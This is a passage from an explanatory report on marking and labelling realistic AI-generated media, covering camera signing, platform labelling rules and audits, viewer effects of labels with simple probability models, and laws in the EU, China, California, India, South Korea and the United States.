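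Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone also signs photographs in the C2PA format. Apple chose its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode that signs the data at the image sensor and sends it to Apple's servers, which turn it into a finished picture with Apple's signature. Software developers quickly objected that people could use the mode to photograph a screen.

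Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, explains that an ordinary phone's processor can't verify that its data came from the sensor. An attacker can buy an adapter and use it to feed a fake video from a computer into the phone as if the camera had filmed it. An app on the phone will then sign the fake, which Jang calls "garbage in, gospel out". To close this gap, Jang proposes that the sensor and processor authenticate each other and encrypt the data between them, and that a protected part of the processor do the signing. Someone could still get a fake signed by playing it on a good screen and filming it.

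Signed photographs can also endanger the people who take them. A record of the time, place and device would help a court, but it would also help a police force looking for a witness. C2PA doesn't require a photographer's name and allows people to remove details. Google's phone stores the location outside the part of the file that the hash protects, so the location is easy to remove but also easy to change. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into a Pixel photograph, and an approved checking tool displayed it without a warning. InfoQ also reports the objection that Apple's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's own servers.

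Human rights groups have long wanted this technology. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes Apple's feature and recalls that his organisation, WITNESS, and the Guardian Project began building their own tools about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places like Syria as fake. They approached the major technology companies, including Apple in around 2016, but were too early. Their tool, now called ProofMode, was meant to let ordinary witnesses answer such denials.

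The difficulty is that many witnesses won't own a signing camera. Suppose again that a share f of clips are fake and a share k of the fakes have a readable mark, and let c be the share of real clips with a camera credential. If no fake has a camera credential, the chance that a clip with neither a mark nor a credential is fake is:

f(1−k) / (f(1−k) + (1−f)(1−c))

With 30% of clips fake, this gives:

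| Real clips with a camera credential | If no fakes are marked | If nine-tenths of fakes are marked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 5% |
| 50% | 46% | 8% |
| 90% | 81% | 30% |

As more people sign their footage, genuine unsigned video from old phones and cheap doorbell cameras looks more suspicious. If 90% of real clips had credentials and no fakes were marked, a careful viewer would have reason to doubt any unsigned clip. Marking most of the fakes would bring the chance that a clip with neither credentials nor a mark is fake back to 30%. A developer that marks even a harmless generated clip of a fox on a bus therefore helps people who film real foxes and can't afford a camera that signs its footage.

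## Platform labels and what they do to viewers

Few people will run a funny clip through a checking tool, but a platform can check for them by reading the file's watermark or credential, or by asking the poster about AI use. It can then show the answer beside the video in plain words. YouTube, TikTok and Meta require labels on realistic AI content, while X introduced its first such requirement in 2026, for one narrow kind of video. Many AI clips still appear without a label, and viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a clip is real.

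### What each platform requires

YouTube has the most detailed rule. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI use if they generate "a realistic scene that didn't actually occur" (such as a tornado moving towards a real city), alter footage of a real event or place, or make a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. Creators don't have to disclose AI use for a scene of someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world, or for minor edits such as beauty filters and colour correction.

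YouTube asks creators a yes-or-no question about AI when they upload a video. For photorealistic content, the label may appear on the player for Shorts (YouTube's short videos) or directly below longer videos. Labels on animation and other less realistic content go in the description, where few people look. YouTube can also add a label on its own if the clip came from one of its AI tools, contains C2PA metadata or sets off its detectors. Creators can usually remove a label added because of a detector, but not one based on C2PA metadata.

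TikTok (2024) requires a label on AI content that shows "realistic-appearing scenes or people". Posters can use TikTok's own label or add a clear caption, watermark or sticker. Rodrigue (2026) notes in *TikTok AI disclosure policy* that the rule covers images and audio as well as video, but exempts basic AI editing. TikTok may label, restrict or remove clips that don't comply. It also bans some fakes even when they are labeled, including fake crisis events and fake authoritative sources. This ban could cover the cable car video and its invented presenter.

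On 2 December 2026, Meta extended its labeling rule, which already covered photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, to photorealistic images. The pictures of the escaped wolf and the damaged railway bridge, probably the two most disruptive hoaxes discussed so far, would have been exempt under the old rule. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the test is whether viewers could reasonably mistake the content for a real image, video or recording. Clearly stylized work and minimal edits are exempt.

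X bans "inauthentic media" only if it may cause widespread confusion about public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. In November 2025 it began putting a "manipulated media" label on some posts, but when PiunikaWeb tested the label, it appeared only in the app (*X launches manipulated media labels*, 2025). A rule from March 2026 requires people who earn money from X to disclose AI in the videos of armed conflict they post. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes it as X's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI.

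The rabbits on the trampoline would fare as follows:

| Platform | Must the poster disclose AI? | Where viewers would see the label | If the poster says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Yes | On the player, if posted as a Short | YouTube may add a label; repeat offenders risk removal or loss of advertising income |
| TikTok | Yes | On the post, or in the poster's own caption or sticker | TikTok may label, restrict or remove the clip |
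| Facebook and Instagram | Yes | On the post | Meta may stop recommending the clip, and eventually the account |
| X | No | Nowhere, unless X decides the clip is manipulated media | Probably nothing |

A caption that credits a home security camera doesn't satisfy TikTok's rule. X's rule doesn't apply to the rabbit video, because the video doesn't confuse anyone about a public issue.

The platforms' definitions differ most on clips that look photographic but show something impossible, such as the elephant doing stunts. YouTube exempts clips of someone floating in space, which suggests that an impossible event can make a clip unrealistic however good the picture is. Meta's test depends on what viewers could reasonably believe, which is closer to what makes something a hoax but harder to apply, because viewers differ. For example, the elephant clip circulated with a joke about older people who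 would believe it.

All these rules depend on the uploader, who may not know where the clip came from. Someone who reposts the airport kangaroo clip thinking it is real will answer "no" to YouTube's question. For reposts like this, a platform has to find the evidence itself.

### How often the label appears

In October 2025, to test whether platforms label AI-generated videos, The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only YouTube labeled the video. The label was in the description, which viewers had to open, and read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms removed the credential, so nobody who downloaded the clip could use it to check the clip's origin.

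One clip per platform is too small a sample to estimate a labelling rate. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, released a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators.

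Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 items (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Most of the failures happened because platforms couldn't read some of the metadata that marks files as AI-generated. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google record AI generation in C2PA credentials, while Meta uses an older type of photo metadata. LinkedIn read only C2PA credentials, so it missed everything from Meta. Instagram apparently read only the older metadata. Pinterest read both but couldn't handle Google's more complicated credentials, so it missed everything from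 Google. If the test files came from the three companies in roughly equal numbers, that would explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored two-thirds.

This is fairly encouraging, because a platform can learn to read a second format much more easily than it can learn to recognize a fake from its appearance. But these files all came from large companies that mark their output. Platforms would presumably be less likely to label an unmarked clip from an open-weight model or a screen recording that had lost its metadata.

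AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, looked at posts by real users. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's top search results had labels. On Instagram, 23% did, but that was only 3 of 13 posts. The TikTok figure is higher than in Indicator's audits, perhaps because some real users disclose AI use voluntarily, while Indicator was testing what the platforms would label on their own.

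Platforms like to report how many labels they have applied. Rodrigue puts TikTok's total at more than a billion videos, but nobody can judge that result without knowing how many AI videos TikTok missed. Timing also matters. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) points out that platforms don't always flag AI videos right away, even when they can detect them. A label added two days late would have missed much of the trampoline clip's audience.

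The newest of these audits is from March 2026, before OpenAI added watermarks to its images and before Meta's December change. TikTok also joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026). The rates are probably better now, especially for still images, but Meta says it can't label all AI content.

### Whether viewers notice

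Meta has released some very large numbers about how people respond to its "AI info" label. The figures in Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) cover 29 days in October 2024:

| | Label views | Label actions, such as clicks | Actions per million views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 70 |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 60 |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 3,200 |

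On Facebook, people clicked the "AI info" label about once in every 15,000 views. Meta counts a view whenever an app displays the label, even if nobody looks at it, so a trillion views doesn't mean that people noticed it a trillion times. The low click rate doesn't show that they ignored it either, because someone who reads "AI info" under a picture of a dancing dog already knows enough not to need to click.

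The low click rate shows that information behind a click reaches almost nobody, which is a problem for how Meta treats edited content. If a file's metadata shows that someone edited it with AI but didn't create it that way, Meta puts this information in the post's menu instead of on the post. That is sensible for a brightened photograph, but it also hides the information when someone has added a large hole to a real photograph of a bridge.

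In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Dilrukshi Gamage, Arosha Bandara and colleagues showed 911 people social media posts with either no label or one of ten label designs, which varied in wording, colour, position and detail. Labels made people more likely to believe that the content was AI-generated or edited, and how much people trusted a label depended on its design. But labels didn't significantly change whether people said they would like, comment on or share the posts.

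For a harmless hoax, this result is close to ideal. People who share the rabbits because they are funny do no damage as long as the next viewer also sees the label. The result is worse for the fake mushroom cloud that people linked to Ukraine, because there the aim would be to stop the clip from spreading. The participants were also looking at posts for a study, and someone scrolling quickly through a feed will miss more labels than they did. Copies shared in a family group chat may have no label at all.

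### "Made with AI" or "misleading"

A label can describe how someone made a clip or warn that the clip may mislead. "Made with AI" would be equally true of the rabbits, a fake missile strike and a cartoon. "Misleading" refers to a mistake viewers are likely to make, so a platform needs to know the caption and the context before using it.

People understand the two kinds of label differently. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Epstein, Fang and colleagues asked people in five countries which content various terms should apply to. Participants connected "AI generated" with content AI had made, whether or not it was misleading. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" more with misleading content, including content made without AI. X's "manipulated media" label would therefore sound like an accusation of deception if applied to something as openly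 artificial as the original kangaroo clip.

*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. All the labels lowered belief in the posts' claims. Labels that mentioned only AI generation had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post, much as Gamage and colleagues found. A platform that wants to slow a clip's spread probably needs to use a stronger warning or stop recommending the clip.

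Even a clear warning may not remove a fake's influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The confession affected some participants' judgement of the person's guilt even though they had read and believed the warning. Similarly, a child who knows that a clip of a gentle crocodile is AI-generated might still come away thinking crocodiles are gentler than they are, though that would be hard to blame on the label.

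For harmless hoaxes, plain wording about AI is the better choice. It corrects the false belief without accusing the maker of anything, and a platform can apply it from a watermark alone. It would be too weak for a fake of an unfolding emergency. Meta has a stronger "High Risk" label for such cases but doesn't always use it. *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the company's choice to leave up an AI war video without that label. The Board also wanted Meta to write separate rules for AI content, covering labels, disclosure and how the company preserves provenance.

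### When a real clip gets the label

In 2024 photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on real photographs that people had only retouched. Meta had been applying the label to pictures whose metadata mentioned an AI tool. It changed the wording to "AI info", which is less likely to be false because it is so vague.

The worry that AI labels reduce credibility is reasonable. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on news headlines. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even if it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A second experiment found that people reacted this way because they assumed AI had written the headline entirely without human supervision.

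People may react differently to AI labels on video than on headlines. An AI-written headline can be true, but an AI-generated clip of a flood isn't a recording of any flood, so it makes more sense to doubt the clip. A mistaken label is also more damaging on video, because if a platform labels a witness's genuine phone video as AI-generated, viewers have good reason to dismiss it completely.

Information about editing can have a similar effect. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a social media feed with provenance details. The details helped participants doubt deceptive images and videos. But when the provenance was incomplete or invalid, some also disbelieved honest content.

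Mistaken labels matter more when a platform misses most fakes, because they make up a larger share of its labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clips are fake, and the platform wrongly labels 1% of the 700 real ones, or seven clips. If it also labels 90% of the fakes, 7 of its 277 labels are wrong, or 2.5%. If it labels only 30% of the fakes, 7 of 97 are wrong, or 7%. Viewers then have more reason to suspect that any given label is a mistake, including a correct label on a hoax they want to believe.

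Instagram warned in December that its systems "may not always get this right" and offered creators a review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that stricter enforcement could bring more false positives. A review helps a creator whose rabbit video loses a few days of views, but it would be slow for someone whose footage of an arrest matters most on the day they post it.

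### What a missing label suggests

Labels also change how people see unlabeled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, people who saw news headlines without any warnings were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. Another group saw the word "FALSE" on some of the false headlines. They were willing to share 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a warning. They seem to have assumed that someone had checked the headlines without warnings.

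Whether the warnings reduced sharing overall depends on how many false headlines had one. If L is the share with a warning, and the two percentages stay the same whatever L is, then warnings reduce total sharing of false headlines when:

16.1L + 36.2(1 − L) < 29.8

This gives L greater than about 32%. Indicator's first audit found that platforms labelled 33% of AI posts, almost exactly where the benefit would disappear. The comparison is loose, since "FALSE" is a much stronger warning than "AI info" and was applied to headlines. People who rarely saw a warning would also have less reason to trust content without one, so the real threshold is probably lower. But a platform can't assume that labelling a few fakes is better than labelling none.

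Some extra confidence in unlabelled clips is justified. Suppose again that 300 of every 1,000 clips are fake. If a platform labels 270 of the fakes and no real clips, 730 clips have no label and 30 of those are fake, which is about 4%. If it labels only 90 of the fakes, 210 of the 910 unlabelled clips are fake, or about 23%. The formula is the one for clips without a watermark, f(1−k)/(1−fk), where k is now the share of fakes with a label. With the rates that Indicator measured in March, it gives:

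| Fakes with a label | Rate measured on | Chance that an unlabelled clip is fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| 14% | Instagram | 27% |
| About a third | TikTok | 22% |
| About half | YouTube | 18% |
| 67% | LinkedIn and Pinterest | 12% |
| 90% | None of them | 4% |

In March, a missing label on Instagram gave viewers almost no information about whether a post was fake. This is a problem when viewers overestimate how many fakes are labelled. If labels cover 30% of fakes but viewers think they cover 90%, viewers would put the chance that an unlabelled clip is fake at 4%, when it is nearly six times as high. IPTC quotes Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, making a similar point about Indicator's results. He warned that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

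Labelling 90% of fakes can still mislead viewers if the unlabelled 10% are the malicious ones. Harmless fakes are the easiest to label, because many of their makers use mainstream generators and have no strong reason to hide it. Someone faking a massacre will choose a tool that leaves no mark. Suppose 270 of the 300 fakes are harmless and labelled, while the other 30 are malicious and unlabelled. An unlabelled clip still has only a 4% chance of being fake, but all of those fakes are malicious, and viewers have become less suspicious of them.

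That is a reason for platforms to tell people what a missing label means, not a reason to leave the rabbits unlabelled. Leaving them unlabelled wouldn't change the number of malicious fakes, and viewers would have more unlabelled fakes to sort through. A short note that many AI videos have no label would be accurate, though it might also encourage the blanket suspicion that general warnings about deepfakes produced. Pennycook and colleagues found another remedy in their headline experiment. When they also marked some true headlines as true, people stopped treating the unmarked false ones as more believable. The equivalent for video would be a label on verified recordings, but, like camera credentials, it would make other genuine clips look less credible.

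### Being paid for views

Many people who post fakes earn money from the attention, and a label might reduce their earnings. If viewers love a clip of rabbits partly because they think the rabbits are real, a label spoils part of the appeal. YouTube promises that disclosure "won't limit a video's audience" or its eligibility to earn money, and Meta says much the same about recommendations. But neither company can promise that viewers will enjoy a clip as much once they know it is fake.

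Suppose a clip earns its maker $500 without a label and $400 with one. Hiding the AI gains $100. If the platform catches a fraction q of undisclosed clips and the penalty costs the maker P dollars, disclosure pays when:

qP > 100

To cancel out $100 earned by breaking a rule, a platform that catches 67% of violations needs a penalty of about $150, while one that catches 14% needs about $710. The $100 is an invented figure, and a platform's labelling rate is only a rough guide to how often it would catch someone, but the calculation shows why poor detection weakens a rule that looks strict.

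When Meta detects an undisclosed AI clip, its new penalty can limit the clip to people who already follow the account. This could remove most of a viral clip's audience, which comes from recommendations. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that creators can become eligible again by disclosing that they used AI. This is fair to people who forgot, but someone could also post without a label, collect the early views, and add the label only if Meta notices. A clip that spreads as fast as the trampoline rabbits would get most of its views before even a quick penalty.

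Penalties against whole accounts are harder to avoid. Meta stops recommending accounts that repeatedly post undisclosed AI content, and YouTube can suspend creators from its Partner Programme, which pays them a share of advertising revenue. These penalties should affect the people who post the most. AI Forensics found that accounts specializing in automated AI content produced over 80% of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results.

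X's only disclosure rule is tied to pay. Under the March 2026 policy, someone in its revenue-sharing programme who posts an undisclosed AI video of an armed conflict loses payments for 90 days, and a second violation means a permanent ban from the programme. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that X doesn't stop people from posting such videos. An account that posts them for political reasons loses nothing, and the rule doesn't cover accounts that make their money from fake kangaroo videos.

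X's approach is narrow, but it targets the motive of people who fake war footage for money. Extending it to all realistic AI clips would work well for harmless hoaxes. The maker of the rabbit video could still post it and enjoy fooling people, but would have to disclose the AI to be paid. The rule wouldn't affect income from outside the platform, such as the Arizona creator's commissions.

Platforms have mostly directed enforcement at more serious subjects. In July 2026 TikTok announced a test of ways to detect accounts that post AI spam about politics, money and medicine, Southern reports. Indicator's *AI labels* reports that in February 2026 YouTube banned six channels and demonetized four others over fake courtroom videos, but only after journalists had investigated them. It makes sense to start with fake verdicts and medical advice. For now, an account that posts undisclosed animal videos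 on TikTok or YouTube risks little more than a label.

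## What the law requires of realistic but harmless fakes

Platforms can relax their own labelling rules at any time, but governments in Europe, Asia and California now require some marking of AI footage. Suppose somebody generates a new clip of rabbits on a trampoline today and posts it with the old caption about a security camera. In all of these places, a large developer has to mark the clip or give notice that it is synthetic. The duties of the person who posts it vary much more from place to place.

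### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with synthetic media in Article 50, which gives separate duties to "providers" and "deployers". Providers are roughly the developers discussed so far, companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. Deployers are people and organisations that use one professionally.

Under Article 50(2), providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty applies to both cartoons and fake doorbell recordings. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt, so software that brightens a real rabbit video need not mark the result. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that material used only during film production needs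 no mark unless it is the final output.

Article 50(4) requires deployers who make a "deep fake" to disclose that it is artificial. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without a tool.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Generators launched since August had to comply from the start. A briefing from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, gives a later deadline, 2 February 2027, for making watermark detection work across different systems. Deployers got no extra time, but nobody has to label deep fakes generated before August 2026,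 so the original trampoline clip doesn't need a label.

### Whether invented rabbits are "existing"

The AI Act's definition of a deep fake sets two conditions. The content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must be able to pass for something genuine or true when it isn't. The trampoline clip clearly meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first is arguable, because "existing" could mean a particular thing, such as a named politician or the railway bridge in Lancaster. The clip copies no particular rabbit or garden, and the event never happened.

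The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject this narrow reading and require only that the subject could plausibly exist or have existed. Animals count as "entities" and realistic scenes as "events", so the rabbits are a deep fake under the Guidelines, whether or not the person who posted them meant to deceive anyone.

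The Commission argues that the law aims to prevent deception, and that a plausible invention can deceive people as well as a copy can. The obvious objection is that this reading makes the word "existing" almost redundant, since legislators could have written "realistic" instead. *Always read the label*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that the technology industry had hoped for a narrower definition. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

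The Commission does not count content as a deep fake if it defies nature and has no potential to mislead, such as dragons, elephants driving cars, or mice arguing about cheese. A scene must meet both conditions, and deployers must consider everyone they can expect to reach, including children and older people. If part of that audience would believe the clip, that may be enough to make it a deep fake. If someone posts a clip of an elephant doing impossible stunts and jokes that older people will fall for it, the joke is evidence that they expected the clip to mislead people.

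### Who has to tell viewers

Most pranksters don't have to disclose anything in the EU. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission gives the example of an individual who makes deep fakes and shares them on social media. The exemption ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity. A teenager who posts the rabbits for fun doesn't have to label them, and money from a single popular clip probably doesn't count as regular income. The Arizona kangaroo creator, who earned commissions over three months, would probably lose the exemption. He lives outside the EU, but the Commission counts posting on the open internet as directing a deep fake at people in the EU.

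The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, the lower amount applies, so a creator trading as a small business with a turnover of €60,000 could be fined at most €1,800.

Re-captioning falls almost entirely outside Article 50. Someone who only passes on a clip hasn't used an AI system, so they aren't a deployer, even if they earn money from the post. The account that presented the airport kangaroo as real news would have had no duty under the Act. The maker also doesn't have to anticipate what strangers will do with a clip beyond its foreseeable audience.

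Platforms that only host other people's clips aren't deployers either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels but can't require it under this Act. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of realistic fakes among the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce the risks they create. Much therefore depends on whether platforms read the hidden mark the developer had to add, and they often failed to do so in the March 2026 audits.

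### When the work is evidently art

Deployers have a lighter duty if the deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". They still have to disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film's makers could disclose it in the credits.

This helps film-makers much more than hoaxers because of the word "evidently". According to the European Commission, the work's nature must be clear to viewers, and ambiguous work gets the ordinary label. If a work is both creative and informative, the informative side prevails. A mock documentary on a streaming service could qualify, but the same footage posted as a real doorbell recording could not, because a hoax works only while its nature isn't evident. A fake travel report about a cable car would also need the ordinary label.

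Boris Eldagsen's *The Electrician* is harder to judge. A picture in the creative category of a photography competition is evidently art, so he could have disclosed the AI in a note beside it. But he would have had to disclose it by the time the judges first saw the picture, which would have spoiled his test. Joan Fontcuberta presented the fiction in his cosmonaut exhibition as history, so he would have more trouble if he made it with AI today.

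### The code of practice

In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for complying with Article 50. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single kind of mark is enough for content that people can share online. Providers who sign the code therefore commit to using both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. OpenAI had adopted both for images a month earlier.

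Providers must also offer a detector, and most must offer it for free. If the general public might see their systems' output, the detector must be open to the public. Where feasible, it must indicate whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark. Providers must forbid users to remove metadata marks, although those who release open-source systems need only advise against it. Providers may also offer a button that adds a visible label, but they don't have to.

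Deployers who sign the code agree to use an icon with the capital letters "AI", or an equivalent label. Viewers must be able to notice it without clicking. On a video it should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that screenshots and short extracts carry it too. A notice that viewers have to open, like the one YouTube put on The Washington Post's test video, wouldn't be enough. In user tests the icons were clearer with a word added, so the EU offers one version for "generated" content and another for "modified" content, which would suit a real photograph that someone had altered substantially.

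About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs among the providers that signed, but not Midjourney or Kling AI. Article 50 still binds companies that don't sign. They have to prove in some other way that their marks work, and can expect more questions from regulators.

Black Forest Labs' signature is useful because the company releases open-weight models. Article 50 doesn't exempt open-source systems, but its marking duty applies to complete systems, not to models that are only components of them. The Commission and the code only encourage developers to build watermarks into their models. Someone who downloads a model without a built-in watermark and makes rabbit videos at home for fun can still post them without any mark.

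### China

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have been in force since 1 September 2025. The law professor Zhang Linghan, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, says they cover the whole chain of production, dissemination and use.

The company that generates a realistic video must put a visible label on its opening frame and near the player. It must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them.

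Platforms then have to check the metadata of uploads and label them accordingly. If the hidden label is there, the platform tells viewers that the clip is AI-generated. If it is missing but the user has declared AI use, the platform labels the clip as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the clip as suspected of being AI-generated. These distinctions convey uncertainty better than a plain label, though viewers may not pay attention to them.

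Ordinary users have duties too. Asia Growth Partners' *AI-generated content labeling measures* explains that they must declare and label generated content when they publish it, and that no one may delete, alter, forge or conceal labels. Unlike the European rules, the measures don't exempt hobbyists, so the teenager with the rabbits would have to declare that they were generated.

Article 9 of the measures still allows a user to get a file without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in place. The user has to ask for it, and the company must first set out the user's own labelling duties in its user agreement, then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. This exception suits a film-maker who needs an unmarked shot, but an anonymous satirist has good reason to avoid a record that the authorities could consult.

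A labelled fake can still be illegal. China's 2022 rules on synthetic media forbid people to use it to make or spread "fake news information", and they don't require proof of harm. A fake news report about a cable car might break that rule, but a fake home video of rabbits is less likely to, because it doesn't look much like news. Chinese police can also detain people for up to ten days for deliberately disturbing public order with false reports of disasters.

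### California

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day Article 50 starts to apply.

The developer must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio file. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique number for the file, and it must be extremely hard to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. The developer must also provide a free detector and offer users a visible disclosure, which they may decline. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

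The person who posts the rabbits has no duty under this law, whether or not they earn money from the clip. From January 2027, the amendment requires large platforms to check uploaded files for provenance data and show users what they find, and it bars them from knowingly removing that data. Since the platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped the credential, this could change more for viewers than the duty on developers does. From the same date, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly host generators that lack the hidden disclosure. This rule goes further than Article 50 on open-weight models, although it can't affect copies people already have.

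### India and South Korea

India's rules for online services, amended in February 2026, define synthetic content as material that seems real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for real. The rabbits fit that description. Services that generate such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer, and label the post if it is. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this.

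The Indian rules also require generation services to prevent certain content altogether, including content that misrepresents a real-world event "as having occurred" in a way that is likely to deceive. Taken literally, this could cover the rabbits. But the clause appears alongside child abuse material, forged records and explosives, which suggests that it was meant for more serious content. An invented event also may not count as a "real-world event", just as invented rabbits may not count as "existing" ones under the AI Act.

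South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer AI services must clearly notify people or label the output when sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality. For artistic work they can do this in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment. The duty doesn't apply to ordinary users. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

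A label would probably not have protected the man who posted the picture of the escaped wolf. South Korea's Criminal Act separately makes obstructing public officials by deception punishable by up to five years in prison. That offence depends on how the deception affects the officials' work, and it would apply equally to a picture made in an ordinary photo editor.

### How far the United States could go

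American states have less room to ban hoaxes because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a good deal of false speech. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration. The federal Stolen Valor Act made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down six to three.

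Four of the six justices held that falsity alone doesn't put a statement outside the First Amendment. Laws against fraud and perjury differ because they punish lies that take people's money or corrupt a trial. The four also pointed to a public database of medal holders, which would let anyone check a claim without restricting speech. The other two applied a less demanding test but still found the law too broad, partly because it could punish lies that harmed no one.

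A ban on harmless hoaxes would have the same fault. The trampoline caption is a lie, but nobody lost money or a fair trial because of it. The four justices accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money, so a state might reply that many hoaxers earn money when people watch their videos. But viewers of the rabbits paid nothing, and it is uncertain whether advertising income would count. The database is fairly similar to a watermark detector, because both let people check a claim without punishing whoever made it.

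*Kohls v. Bonta* tested these principles on AI video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement that used an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her. He had labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content.

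AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, noting that the disclaimer would fill the whole screen in Kohls's video and obscure the joke. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment and AB 2655 for conflicting with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

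If California can't ban deceptive videos of candidates just before an election, it is unlikely to be able to ban fake videos of rabbits. The comparison isn't perfect, because courts protect political speech especially strongly, but the state also had a much better reason to act against election fakes than it would against animal clips.

The ruling is less of a threat to the AI Transparency Act because a hidden disclosure doesn't obscure the video's message, and the user decides whether to add a visible one. Courts have long let governments require companies to give plain factual information in their advertising, though it isn't settled whether that reasoning extends to data inside a user's video. A law that put a large label on every realistic clip, including satire, would be much more vulnerable.

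American law can still punish hoaxes for their consequences. Since 1992 the Federal Communications Commission has barred radio and television stations from knowingly broadcasting false reports of crimes or catastrophes if substantial public harm is foreseeable and the broadcast causes it. Diverting the police or rescue services counts as harm. If a station clearly describes a programme as fiction, harm is presumed not to be foreseeable. The wolf picture would be a good test of such a rule, but the Commission's rule doesn't cover people who post online.

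The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a developer can refuse to make the rabbits, or put a logo on them, without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

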